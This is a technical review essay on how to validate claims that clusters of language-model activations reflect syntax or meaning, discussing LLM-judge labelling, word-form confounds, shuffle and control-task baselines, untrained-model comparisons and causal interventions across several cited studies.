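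The syntactic share stays fairly high through the first two thirds of the layers in Qwen3-8B and the first half in Llama. It then shrinks, and mixed clusters become more common. According to the study's summary, syntax dominates the clusters through most of the network. This description fits Qwen better than Llama, where the two overall shares are almost equal.

Some of the change with depth could come from the tokens that HDBSCAN leaves out of clusters, which make up about 35% of tokens in early layers and 60% in later ones. If commas and word endings stop forming dense groups, the share of syntactic clusters will fall even if the remaining clusters stay the same. Following a fixed set of tokens through the layers would separate this effect from a real change in the clusters.

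The judge labelled no cluster in either model as explained by the predicted next tokens alone. This is only weak evidence against the prediction account of clustering, in which late layers group tokens by what may follow them, because the prompt describes the predicted tokens as auxiliary evidence. Prepositions also share both a word class and a likely continuation, so the judge may label a cluster of them by word class without considering the continuation. The share of clusters explained by both rises towards the last layers in each model, which fits the prediction account.

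### What counts as syntactic

The classification prompt defines "syntactic" broadly, to include grammatical function, word form, punctuation, formatting, the way words split into pieces, and position in the sentence. "Semantic" covers meaning, topic, entities and knowledge of the world. Clusters of commas, "-ing" fragments or words that open a sentence therefore all count as syntactic.

The 53.2% for Qwen is therefore a poor estimate of how many clusters have a syntactic role in the narrower sense of part of speech, grammatical function or phrase. Leaving aside the mixed clusters, it is closer to an upper limit. The semantic share has a similar problem. A cluster of only "the" would count as syntactic and a cluster of only "river" would probably count as semantic, but the tokens in each may be grouped simply because they are the same word.

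The broad definition also affects the comparison between models. Llama and Qwen use different tokenizers, and a tokenizer that cuts words into more pieces will produce more clusters of fragments. This could account for some of the eight-point difference between the two models' syntactic shares.

It may also explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. Sajjad and colleagues counted lexical and syntactic clusters separately and found that lexical clusters dominated the lower layers, while syntactic ones were more common higher up. If we count both kinds as syntactic, a model with that pattern will look syntactic from the first layer onward, much as Llama and Qwen do. Running the judge again with separate options for grammatical function, word form, punctuation, fragments and position would show whether the older pattern holds in these models too. The clusters and contexts already exist,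 so this would take little extra work.

### Comparing clusters across models and languages

Two models can have similar percentages but different clusters. *Beyond Linear Concepts* measures how well clusters align between models with an extended Rand index. The score is high between Qwen3 models of different sizes for layers at similar relative depths. It is substantially lower between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, where the same pattern appears only weakly.

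Both models read the same sentences, so if clusters depended only on the grammar and topics of the text, the two models should agree more than they do. Some of the disagreement may come from the tokenizers, because the study has to average over tokens when one model splits a word that the other keeps whole. The randomness in UMAP is a less likely cause, since models within the Qwen family agree well even though their comparisons also use separate UMAP runs.

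The study also pairs clusters from two training stages of Tulu 3 and compares their names. At layer 14 the closest pairs make sense, such as one in which both clusters are named "Month names". At layer 15, one of the closest pairs matches "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols". The study takes such mismatches as a sign that training changed the concepts at that layer. Poor labels could produce the same mismatches, and so could the matching rule, which favours small clusters. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, two clusters of 50 tokens that share no members have a matching cost of about 2 × 50 / 100,000 = 0.001, if membership is all or nothing. The study accepts any pair below 0.0025, so it would accept these two clusters as a match.

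A further experiment, on English and Mandarin, has a better control. It clusters text from both languages together and measures how much a sentence and its translation overlap in the clusters they activate. For Qwen3-8B the average overlap is 0.244. Shuffling the pairs, so that each English sentence is matched with an unrelated Mandarin one, only lowers it to 0.201, so more than four fifths of the overlap does not depend on translation. For GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, the figures are 0.141 and 0.140.

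Similar spelling can explain little of the excess in Qwen, because English and Mandarin share hardly any written forms except digits, punctuation and some names. The judge labelled clusters that were active in both sentences of at least 2% of the translation pairs. Among these, semantic clusters contributed a prominent share of the excess in early layers. But much of the excess came from unlabelled clusters, so this result does not show that shared clusters are mainly semantic.

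### Telling a real cluster from a decoy

A judge can also test whether clusters are coherent without naming them, as in the 2026 clustering of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The activations came from layer 20, for about 25 million tokens in documents cut to 512 tokens each. The author took a random million of these activations, centred them, scaled them to length 1, and learned 64 clusters from them with k-means. The author then split each cluster repeatedly, using k-means with k = 2, until there were 2,048.

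Many of the clusters look linguistic. One of the first 64 contains nouns. It splits into physical things and abstract or social things, which split further into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. The verbs split less neatly, with "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides of the first split. Three of the smallest clusters contain the word "in", one after verbs, one in medical contexts and one at the start of sentences. These are the most interesting examples because only the context differs. They are also hand-picked, and the author wrote the labels after looking at the contents.

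In the coherence test, the judge (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) received two sets of 20 snippets, each with one token marked. The real set came from a single cluster and the decoy set from 20 different clusters. The judge had to pick the real set, which guessing would achieve half the time. Over 500 trials for each number of clusters, it succeeded about 97% of the time, and it did nearly as well with 64 clusters as with 2,048. When the sets came from the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer, it succeeded about 79% of the time.

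If the judge always recognises a coherent group and otherwise guesses, these scores imply that 94% of clusters and 58% of SAE features are coherent. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the author points out that the comparison was uneven. Each set contained the 20 best examples available. With 64 clusters, there were about 161,000 candidates per cluster, so the best 20 were the top 0.01%. With 65,536 SAE features, there were only about 39 candidates per feature, so the best 20 were about half of them and included many weak examples. Even with 2,048 clusters, there would be about 5,000 candidates per cluster, and the best 20 would be the top 0.4%.

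Weak examples make judging harder. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed judges five snippets and asked them to pick out the one that did not activate an SAE feature. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest tenth of activations than for the weakest. Their task is different, so we can't subtract that figure from the 18-point gap between clusters and features, but the effect is large enough to account for much of the gap. A fair comparison would draw examples at random from each cluster and each feature, or from the same part of each ranking. Random examples would also show whether the 97% holds for ordinary members of a cluster, since the test only used those nearest the centroid.

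### Coherent in what respect?

A decoy set comes from 20 clusters, so its marked tokens are usually 20 different words, while a real set might contain the word "in" 20 times. The judge can pick out the real set by counting repeated words, without reading the contexts. A correct choice therefore shows that the real set has a pattern, but not whether the pattern lies in spelling, grammar or meaning.

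Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested this kind of shortcut in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. Boltz-1 predicts the structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Each position in the chain corresponds to a token in text, and which of the 20 amino acids is there corresponds roughly to word form. A judge had to find the intruder among five stretches of protein. Over 5,640 trials it was right 34.3% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were marked was right 36.3% of the time. Of the 17 features that passed the judge's test, 16 also passed with the rule. The judge was also given the protein's name and notes on its biology, but its score gives little evidence that it used them. However, the prompt told it to start from the identity of the amino acids, so a different prompt might have produced a different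 result.

They recommend choosing intruders with the same amino acid as the real examples. For text, this means matching the decoys on word form. The real set would be 20 occurrences of "in" from the medical cluster, and the decoy set 20 from other clusters. A judge that picked the real set would have to be using the context. The snippets should also end at the marked token. In the Qwen2.5 test they continued for up to 25 tokens, so the judge could use words the model had not yet read.

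### Clusters of program code

Program code has one big advantage as a test of syntactic labels: a parser can work out the grammatical category of every token exactly. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* uses this to study three models. The researchers dropped tokens that occurred more than 15,000 times, such as "int" and the semicolon, and formed 350 k-means clusters. They compared these with labels from the syntax tree, the parser's diagram of how a program fits together. These are the results for the last layer of each model before any further training:

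| Model | Clusters in which at least 90% of tokens share a syntax label | Share of syntax labels with a matching cluster |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 94% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 78% | 28% |
| UniXcoder | 27% | 7% |

CodeBERT's 94% may overstate how many of its clusters reflect grammar. Its 328 matching clusters cover only 36 labels, about nine clusters for each. If a label, such as the one for variable names, applies to a large share of the tokens, many clusters will match it without being about grammar. In about a third of CodeBERT's clusters, most tokens also begin with the same letters. Shuffling the syntax labels among the tokens would show how many matches to expect from common labels alone.

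There was no standard set of labels for meaning to compare with. Computer science students who knew the programming language Java and OpenAI's GPT-4o both labelled the same 500 clusters. The first prompts left out the surrounding code, and the model labelled "<" as an opening bracket where it marked a restriction on a type. The researchers then added contexts, worked examples and rules for common confusions. With the improved prompts, 95.8% of the model's labels were acceptable. Its syntactic labels were better than the students' for 38.4% of clusters, and its semantic tags were better for 83.2%.

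These figures come from one expert, who knew which labels were GPT-4o's. The form asked whether the model's labels were "superior", which could sway an expert who expected the model to do well. For semantic tags, the form also required at least three good ones, and the prompt had asked GPT-4o for three to five, so the format may have helped it. The 38.4% is not as poor as it sounds, because the expert could also answer "same", and a label like "closing parenthesis" is hard to improve. The researchers refined the prompt by studying its mistakes, so a stronger test would use new clusters that played no part in the refinement. The result shows that GPT-4o can write labels an expert likes, but not that those labels describe why the tokens cluster together.

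### How to validate a judge

The most obvious check is to have two people each classify a random sample of clusters from the same evidence, without knowing the judge's answers, and see whether the judge agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. Raw agreement is misleading here, because a judge and a person who both assigned types at random in the proportions found for Qwen3-8B would still agree on about 45% of clusters. *Beyond Linear Concepts* reports no human check of its labels and calls them hypotheses for inspection. Its syntactic and semantic shares depend on these labels, unlike its measurements of coverage and alignment.

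The evidence on judges is encouraging for the simpler question of whether a group is coherent. Paulo and Belrose did the intruder test by hand on 56 SAE features from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and their scores for the features correlated at 0.85 with those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the choice of judge mattered a lot, since Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, barely better than guessing. Small settings can matter as much. When Jedryszek and Crook let their judge write up to 512 tokens before answering, instead of 16, its accuracy on groups with a known answer rose from 17% to 97%.

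People and judges may also agree because they take the same shortcut. If both notice that a cluster is full of the word "bank" and stop there, their agreement is no evidence about word sense. It is therefore worth testing whether the label predicts which new tokens belong to the cluster. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle and Boyd-Graber, 2025) uses a version of this test for groups of documents. An annotator reads some items from a group, infers a category and then applies it to other documents. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator at this task. In *C²R* (2026), three people did a similar task for 30 SAE features, first explaining a feature and then predicting where it would be active. GPT-5-mini matched their predictions 97.3% of the time. The correlation between the resulting scores was lower, at 0.74, and a high match rate is weaker evidence if one answer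 is correct most of the time.

The difficulty of such a test depends on which new tokens it uses. Suppose a sample of 100,000 tokens contains 3,000 past-tense verbs, and one cluster consists of 150 of them. The judge labels it "past-tense verbs". If we test the label on equal numbers of members and random non-members, it will be right almost 99% of the time, because few random tokens are past-tense verbs. But the label fits 3,000 tokens in the full sample, and only 5% of them are in the cluster. It doesn't explain why these 150 verbs are in the cluster and the other 2,850 aren't. The non-members should therefore come mainly from neighbouring clusters, and as many as possible should share a word form with a member.

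Jedryszek and Crook applied the same principle to their protein features by turning each description into a prediction and checking it against existing biological records. Every claim about which amino acid a feature responded to held up, but this was almost guaranteed because the model writing the descriptions was given the amino acids. For claims about context, such as "binds zinc", they compared positions only with others that had the same kind of amino acid. Of the 16 claims they could test this way, 11 held up. If text clusters behave similarly, labels should be more reliable about word form than about grammar or meaning.

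Tests of the judge should also include fake clusters. The simplest test mixes in random groups of tokens that match the real clusters in size and roughly in word frequency, and counts how often the judge labels them confidently. If the judge calls half of the random groups semantic, a 40% rate for the real clusters is very little evidence that they are semantic. Random groups that keep occurrences of the same word together are a harder test because they are coherent only in spelling.

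A model with random weights provides another kind of fake cluster. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on such models and, in many settings, got automatic interpretability scores similar to those for trained models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). A plausible reason is that each occurrence of a word like "river" starts from the same embedding vector even when the weights are random, so a feature or cluster can collect copies of one word and look coherent to a judge.

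## Separating word form, grammar and meaning

Suppose a text contains 40 occurrences of "the", 30 of "river" and 30 of "flooded", and an algorithm puts each word in its own cluster. One cluster then contains only determiners, one only nouns and one only verbs. Purity is 100%, and the V-measure and adjusted Rand index are both 1. But a token's spelling already determines its part of speech here, so the clusters add no information about it. Word form is the main confound in claims about the linguistic roles of clusters, and it affects real samples too, because spelling usually determines a word's part of speech.

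### What a cluster adds to the spelling

Conditional mutual information measures how much a cluster adds. Let W be a token's word form, T its linguistic category and C its cluster. Then

I(C; T | W) = H(T | W) − H(T | C, W)

The first term is the uncertainty about the category, in bits, that remains once we know the word form. The second is what remains once we also know the cluster. Both are zero in the example, so the clusters add 0 bits despite their perfect scores.

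When a word is ambiguous, its cluster can add information about its part of speech. Suppose "work" occurs 20 times as a noun and 20 times as a verb, and its occurrences fall into two clusters, one with 18 nouns and 2 verbs, the other with 2 nouns and 18 verbs. The spelling alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the part of speech. Knowing the cluster as well reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the cluster adds 0.53 bits. For a whole sample, we average over word forms, weighted by frequency. Pooling these 40 tokens with the 100 above gives an average of 0.15 bits per token.

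The same formula works for meaning, with word senses in place of parts of speech. To separate meaning from grammar, we can hold the spelling and the part of speech fixed and see whether the cluster still gives information about the sense. "Bank" suits this test because it is a noun whether it means a lender or the side of a river.

Small clusters inflate the estimate. Suppose "run" occurs five times as a noun and five times as a verb, and each occurrence is in a different cluster. The cluster then identifies the occurrence and therefore its tag, so the formula gives 1 bit even though the clusters don't group the noun uses or the verb uses together.

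Shuffling the tags within each word form corrects for this. We keep the clusters fixed, randomly reassign the tags of "run" among its occurrences, and do the same for "work" and every other word. Each word keeps its number of noun and verb tags, but any link between tag and cluster within a word is broken. The average score over a thousand shuffles is the score to expect by chance. For "run", every shuffle also gives 1 bit, so subtracting the average leaves 0. For "work", the average is about 0.02 bits, far below the observed 0.53.

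Tokens from the same document can still give misleading results because they share a topic. If one article about factories contains 15 noun uses of "work", the shuffle counts them as 15 independent observations. Keeping only one occurrence of each word per document avoids this.

### Words with only one category

The within-word test can't detect every kind of grammatical grouping. Suppose one cluster contains ten nouns and another contains ten verbs, and none of these words is ambiguous. The clusters group different words by part of speech, but they add 0 bits of information about the tag because the spelling already determines it.

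A second shuffle detects this kind of grouping. It shuffles the tags among words instead of occurrences, so "river" might become a verb everywhere it occurs. If the twenty words occur equally often, the purity of the two clusters falls from 100% to about 59% on average. If each word had its own cluster, purity would stay at 100%, which would show that the clusters are purely lexical.

Passing the second test doesn't show that the model has analysed any sentence. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) applied k-means to the 50,265 context-free starting vectors of RoBERTa-base. Of the 200 resulting clusters, the study set aside 74, most of which contained only symbols and word fragments. Many of the others contained only verbs, only adjectives or only adverbs. A model can therefore store a word's usual part of speech in the word's starting vector.

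Even these clusters are ambiguous, because the study uses the same two as examples of adverbs and of words ending in "-ly". RoBERTa's input identifies each token by a number, not by its letters, so these words probably cluster because people use them in similar ways. But the clusters alone don't show whether the ending or the part of speech describes them better.

The starting vectors are therefore a useful baseline. If clusters at layer 8 group nouns no better than clusters of the starting vectors do, this grouping is not evidence that the first eight layers computed any grammatical information.

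### Control tasks

The second shuffle adapts an established check on probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from an activation. A probe can reach high accuracy on parts of speech by memorising each word's tag. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept that tag for every occurrence of the word, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

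Selectivity can distinguish between models with similar accuracy. In that study, the second layer of ELMo gave about the same part-of-speech accuracy as a baseline of random representations, but much higher selectivity. Linear probes were also more selective than multilayer networks with similar accuracy.

The method is still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech tagging, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends it as a baseline. The survey summarises a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, but each word must keep the same random label every time it occurs. If "river" received a new random label at each occurrence, a cluster of 30 occurrences of "river" would score 100% with the real tags and poorly with the random labels, so it would look grammatical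 even though it contains only one word.

The number of clusters matters in the same way as the flexibility of a probe. A thousand clusters can isolate many more words than 45 can, so the control is more important with a thousand.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for two reasons. First, they remove the ambiguity of real language. A cluster containing only "work" would be 50% pure with the real tags above and 100% pure with control tags, giving a selectivity of minus 50 points. Second, a lookup table with no trained parameters can solve a control task. It can be wrong only on words missing from the training data, where it guesses the most common tag. If 5% of the test tokens are new words and that guess is right 20% of the time, the table scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 96%.

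There is also evidence that accuracy on a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gave each word a random part of speech and tried three probing methods on a trained model and on one with random weights. All three were substantially less accurate on the random tags when the model had random weights. A comparison between a trained and an untrained model therefore needs a control score for each.

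### Sentences that pull the explanations apart

Properties of a word rarely vary one at a time in a corpus, but researchers can write sentences in which they do. In "They work late" and "Their work ended", "work" is the second word and follows a form of the same pronoun, but it is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second. The form of the pronoun indicates the part of speech, and it comes before "work", so a left-to-right model can use it.

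A similar pair, "Beside the river, the bank" and "Beside the vault, the bank", tests meaning. In both phrases "bank" has the same part of speech, position and preceding word, but its sense differs. If the two uses fall into different clusters, the model may have separated the senses, or the activation of "bank" may just reflect the earlier word "river" or "vault". Replacing "bank" with "tree" helps distinguish these explanations. "Tree" has the same sense in both phrases, so if its activations separate just as strongly, the clusters reflect the topic.

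A test for grammatical function should use each word in each role, as in "The fox chased the nurse" and "The nurse chased the fox". Lexical clusters would put the two foxes together, while grammatical clusters would put the two subjects together. However, the subjects also come first, so they could be clustering by position. An opening such as "Late last night" moves the subject later in the sentence, and enough variation in openings breaks the link between role and position. The passive "The nurse was chased by the fox" helps separate grammatical role from meaning, since its subject is the one being chased.

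Nonsense words remove the influence of what the model already knows about a word. Elman used "zog" for this purpose, and a transformer version of the test could compare the activations for "dax" in "The dax slept" and "They dax it". Nothing about "dax" itself marks it as a noun or a verb, so any consistent separation between the two uses must come from the surrounding words. Tokenizers usually split invented words, and a piece such as "-ed" can reveal the category, so it is best to use the same invented words, without endings, in every frame. Consistent separation would show that the model can infer a category from context, though it may rely more on stored knowledge for familiar words.

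Tests also need to match words by frequency. Determiners are common and most nouns are rare, so clusters based only on frequency would partly match the parts of speech. Comparing nouns with equally common verbs avoids this problem.

In a natural corpus, researchers can build some of these controls into the within-word shuffle by swapping tags only between occurrences at similar positions, or only between those that follow the same word. The noun "work" often follows "the" and the verb often follows "to", so a cluster might just contain tokens that come after "the". Clusters that still add information when the preceding word is the same reflect more than that word. If they add none, the result is harder to interpret, because people also use the preceding word to recognise a noun.

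### Untrained models

Heap and colleagues found that SAE features can look interpretable even in models with random weights. Evidence that a model has learned linguistic categories therefore has to come from the difference between the trained and untrained models on the same test, not from how easily the clusters can be labelled.

That test should use the within-word score, because even an untrained model's clusters can have high purity if they group tokens of the same word. The within-word score removes this effect, but it may still be above zero in an untrained model because attention with random weights mixes neighbouring tokens. For example, "work" after "the" can have a different activation from "work" after "to" without any training. If the clusters add 0.1 bits in the untrained model and 0.5 in the trained model, only the extra 0.4 can be due to training.

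Which weights are random also matters. A model with trained starting vectors and random layers already has the groups of verbs and adverbs found in RoBERTa's vocabulary, whereas a fully random model has none of them. The model with trained vectors is the better baseline for what the layers contribute, and the fully random model is better for what training contributes overall. Random weights also push the tokens' activations closer together, so it is safer to standardise the activations of both the trained model and the baseline, and to use the same number of clusters for each.

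### Many occurrences of one word

The most direct way to rule out word form is to study a single word. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* made maps of "bank", "run" and "the" from their occurrences in a small corpus of English fiction, with 100 tokens of context on each side. It joined each occurrence's starting vector to its vectors from all 24 layers of RoBERTa-large, reduced the result with principal component analysis (PCA, which keeps the directions of greatest variance) and projected it with UMAP. The researchers then labelled each region of the map after reading sentences from it.

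The map of "bank" separates the financial sense from river banks and data banks, and within the financial sense it separates the building from the institution. "Bank of" followed by a noun has two clusters, one for man-made things such as computers and one for natural things such as clouds. Within the natural cluster, solids such as rubble are separate from gases such as mist. All of these "bank of" phrases have the same construction, so grammar can't explain the divisions among them.

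A semantically coherent cluster of one word is not enough to show that the model has separated that word's senses, because the cluster may reflect the surrounding text. RoBERTa reads in both directions, so the vector for "bank" can pick up a trace of a nearby noun such as "computers" or "mist". The map of "the" has a region for vehicles, which must come from the words around it because "the" has no vehicle sense. Another cluster of "the" seems to reflect only the formatting of dialogue.

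The labels are also subjective. According to the study, some clusters had no clear interpretation and others contained sentences that didn't fit. Tagging each occurrence by sense and applying the within-word shuffle would show how much information the clusters add. Since the vectors combine all the layers, the maps can't show where in the network the senses separate.

*Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) examined sentences containing forms of "run", also in RoBERTa. The vectors for the marker that RoBERTa places at the start of a text seemed to group by sentence type, such as imperative or declarative. According to the study, this may be partly an effect of the final punctuation, because the vectors moved sharply when the last chunk, with its punctuation mark, was added. The vectors for "run" seemed to be organised by sense, but this was visible in the third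 and fourth principal components, not in the two with the most variance, so an algorithm that relies on overall distance could miss it. Word form still varied a little, because the study included forms such as "running".

### Clusters of attention keys

In *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention*, Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui (2026) cluster the tokens of a long prompt to speed up a newer model, which can then attend to a few relevant clusters instead of the whole text. They cluster keys, the vectors that attention computes from the activations and uses to set each token's weight. Each layer has several sets of keys, so a key cluster contains tokens whose keys are similar in particular attention heads, though their full activations may be far apart.

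To check how lexical these clusters were, they counted the clusters in which no single token type made up more than half the members. They used four prompts and eight layers, with four sets of keys per layer. Two prompts consisted of repetitive lines pairing long random identifiers, and about 70% of their clusters had no majority token type. The other two contained varied writing on many subjects, and about 90% of their clusters had none.

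Most key clusters are therefore more than copies of one token. But a random group of tokens from ordinary prose would almost never have a majority type either, since even "the" makes up only about 5% of English text. The counts show that some 10% to 30% of the clusters are mainly lexical, but not what the tokens in the others have in common. Few content words are common enough to form a majority in a large cluster. In a prompt of 512,000 tokens with 256 clusters, the average cluster has 2,000 members, so a word would need more than 1,000 occurrences. Variants such as "color" and "colors" also count as different types, so a cluster split between them would have no majority.

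The published examples are more informative about meaning. In one cluster, the members nearest the centroid are words about the environment from distant passages, though the outer members include words about medicine and history. Another cluster comes from a prompt full of lines like "One of the special magic numbers for troubled-arena is: 8154823." The ten saved members nearest its centroid are all negative adjectives, such as "troubled", "weary" and "ashamed". Every line has an adjective in that slot, so grammar and the immediately preceding words can't explain why the negative ones group together. Their starting vectors might explain it, because words with similar meanings often have similar starting vectors. These are also selected examples, and the outer members of the adjective cluster include other tokens from the template.

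### Removing grammar or meaning from sentence vectors

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) separate grammar from meaning by removing one and measuring the effect on the other. They use vectors for whole sentences, so their results are not direct evidence about whether individual tokens cluster. They also defined the groups in advance rather than finding them with an algorithm.

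The study used 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words, covering 96 part-of-speech sequences, called templates. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" share a template but little else. Each sentence also had an English paraphrase with a different structure, and translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. A sentence's syntactic centroid is the average vector of the other sentences with the same template, and its semantic centroid is the average vector of its six translations.

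To remove a centroid s from a sentence vector x, they subtract only the part of x that points along s:

x − (x · s / ‖s‖²) s

Subtracting the whole centroid can create similarity that wasn't there. If a sentence is at (1, 0, 0), its paraphrase at (0, 1, 0) and the centroid at (0, 0, 2), the two sentence vectors have a cosine of 0. Subtracting the centroid from both gives (1, 0, −2) and (0, 1, −2), whose cosine is 0.8. The formula above leaves both original vectors unchanged, because neither has a component along the centroid. Acevedo and colleagues observed the same effect in the early layers of DeepSeek-V3, their main model, with 671 billion parameters.

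To compute their similarity score, they find each sentence's nearest neighbour in one set, then check how close the counterparts of the two sentences are in the other set. The score is near 1 if nearest neighbours match and 0 if the sets are unrelated. With 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 means that the neighbour's counterpart ranks about 300th in closeness on average, which is a clear but far from perfect match.

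The scores for grammar and meaning change differently across the layers. For sentences with the same template, the score exceeds 0.7 in every layer when the vectors of the last six tokens are concatenated. The score is lower but still above 0.4 when the vectors are averaged, which discards word order. For paraphrases, the score is low in the early layers, high in the middle layers and falls again at the last layer. The smaller Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B give broadly similar results, although Gemma's paraphrase score peaks earlier and then dips.

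The high syntactic score in the first layers could come from information stored about each word rather than from any analysis of the sentence. A template is a list of parts of speech, and starting vectors can already contain each word's usual part of speech, so six of these vectors in order nearly determine the template. The rise for paraphrases is harder to attribute to stored information about words, because it appears only after many layers.

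Removing the semantic centroid left the similarity between sentences with the same template largely intact. But removing the syntactic centroid reduced the similarity between paraphrases more than removing a randomly chosen syntactic centroid did. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax may also remove information that matters for meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb. The first experiment also used vectors joined end to end, while the second used averaged vectors, which may account for some of the asymmetry.

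A second set of tests gives a different picture. One used a classifier to identify a sentence's template, and the other checked whether a sentence's paraphrase was among its three nearest. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3 at the best layer for each:

| Removed from the sentence vector | Template identified | Paraphrase in nearest three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Its semantic centroid | 85% | 66% |
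| Its syntactic centroid | 10% | 90% |
| A random semantic centroid | 85% | 83% |
| A random syntactic centroid | 81% | 85% |

Here, removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find, as it did in the two smaller models. Whether meaning depends on syntax in these vectors therefore varies with the measure. The random centroids are a good control because they show that removing an arbitrary direction has little effect.

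The fall from 85% to 10% probably overstates how much syntax was removed. The classifier learned from intact sentences, and the procedure then removed the direction associated with each test sentence's correct template but left evidence for other templates in place. A classifier retrained on the altered vectors might recover some of the lost accuracy. Together, the two centroids account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors in the middle layers, so they leave most of it unexplained.

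### Word, category and combination

Houghton and colleagues split the vectors of individual words into parts instead. They average all the activations of a word in one category, such as "walk" as a verb, and write the average as a sum:

average = overall mean + word part + category part + combination part

The word part is what uses of "walk" have in common, and the category part is what verbs have in common. The combination part is what these two don't predict about "walk" as a verb.

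For example, suppose that in one dimension "walk" averages 2 as a noun and 6 as a verb, while "play" averages 8 and 16. The overall mean is 8. The word part is −4 for "walk" and +4 for "play", and the category part is −3 for nouns and +3 for verbs. Adding the mean and these parts gives 8 − 4 + 3 = 7 for "walk" as a verb. Its actual average is 6, so its combination part is −1. After squaring each part and summing over all four cases, words account for 62% of the variation, categories for 35% and combinations for 4%.

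This defines the study's two main terms precisely. A representation is abstract to the extent that it consists of a part for the word and a part for the category, which each apply across many cases, and holistic to the extent that it has a separate part for their combination, such as "walk as a verb".

The data came from six collections of hand-analysed English text totalling 706,323 tokens. The researchers kept only word forms that occurred at least ten times in each category. This left 78 word forms that were both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that were both subjects and objects. Tests that hold word form fixed can therefore use only a small part of ordinary text. The models were three sizes of OPT-BabyLM, trained on the amount of language a child might encounter, and three sizes of Pythia, trained on about 100 times as many tokens. The researchers estimated each part from two separate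 halves of the data and counted only what the halves had in common, so that chance variation between contexts would not inflate the combination part.

At the deepest layer, the shares were:

| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Category | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Combination | 10–25% | 5–9% |

For nouns and verbs, the combination part was about twice as large in Pythia as in OPT-BabyLM. More training data may lead a model to store more about particular uses, but the two model families also differ in other ways, including their tokenizers. In both families, the word part was almost at right angles to the category part, so removing the category direction left over 99% of the word part. The combination part overlapped with the word and category parts more than chance would predict.

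The combination part also contains grammatical information. Working within one word at a time, the researchers removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained a probe to tell that word's noun uses from its verb uses. In the largest models, the probe's accuracy was 90% for OPT-BabyLM and 94% for Pythia, where guessing gives 50%. For telling subjects from objects, accuracy was 80% and 84%. When the researchers shuffled the labels within each word, as in the within-word shuffle for clusters, accuracy fell to between 50% and 52%, which rules out word form as the explanation.

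A probe could still do well by detecting neighbouring words, such as a "the" or "to" just before the target word. Houghton and colleagues tested a related possibility, that the combination part is carried over from the preceding token. They trained a map on other words to predict each activation from the one before it, and the map explained only 8% to 21% of the combination part at the deepest layer. This is good evidence against this explanation for the averages, but the probe worked on single occurrences, which keep more of their own context. Comparing occurrences that follow the same word would be a stricter test. For subjects and objects, matching by position would also help.

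Architecture accounts for a little of the combination part. The researchers also trained small networks on an artificial language in which words and categories had purely additive effects. Networks with a nonlinear layer still developed a detectable combination part in 45% of runs, against about 5% expected by chance. But it was tiny, with a median below 1% in the widest networks, so this effect is unlikely to account for the much larger shares in the transformers. Measuring the combination part in untrained versions of the same transformers would test this directly.

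The percentages in the table leave out variation between occurrences of a word in the same category. When we include it, the word part accounts for 19% to 38% of the variation in an activation, the category part for 1% to 3% and the combination part for 2% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% is specific to the context. In a sample like this, k-means would therefore reduce the variation within clusters far more by separating "walk" from "play" than by separating nouns from verbs. It could easily group activations by word even where a probe identifies the part of speech with over 90% accuracy.

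## Testing whether the model uses the clusters

A category can be easy to read from a model's clusters and still have no effect on its predictions. Suppose each activation has two entries. The first is 1 or −1 and determines which word the model predicts next. The second is 5 for nouns and −5 for verbs. K-means with k = 2 separates the nouns from the verbs, because the second entry accounts for nearly all the distance between them. But if the later layers multiply that entry by zero, changing it from 5 to −5 for every noun would not change any prediction.

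Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so information that an early layer needed may remain there after it is no longer used. To test whether later layers use a category, researchers intervene by changing an activation during a run while keeping the text and weights the same, then compare the outputs with and without the change. Any difference must come from the intervention.

### Readable but not decisive

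If the output stays the same, the category may still matter, because the model may have the same information elsewhere. GPT-2 small has four attention heads that usually attend from a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested them on 48 sentences such as "The woman by the window is", which can continue with "amused" if the woman is the subject or "dusty" if the window is. They forced all four heads to attend only to "window" at the verb. They then scored the model's predictions on a scale where 1 matches its predictions after "The woman is" and 0 matches its predictions after "The window is".

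The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. On this measure, the four heads didn't clearly matter more than others, since redirecting four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of resampled comparisons. On a second measure, which covered every possible next word, random heads had a larger effect in 3.5% of comparisons. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network also carry information about the subject, or that the heads are left over from an earlier stage of training.

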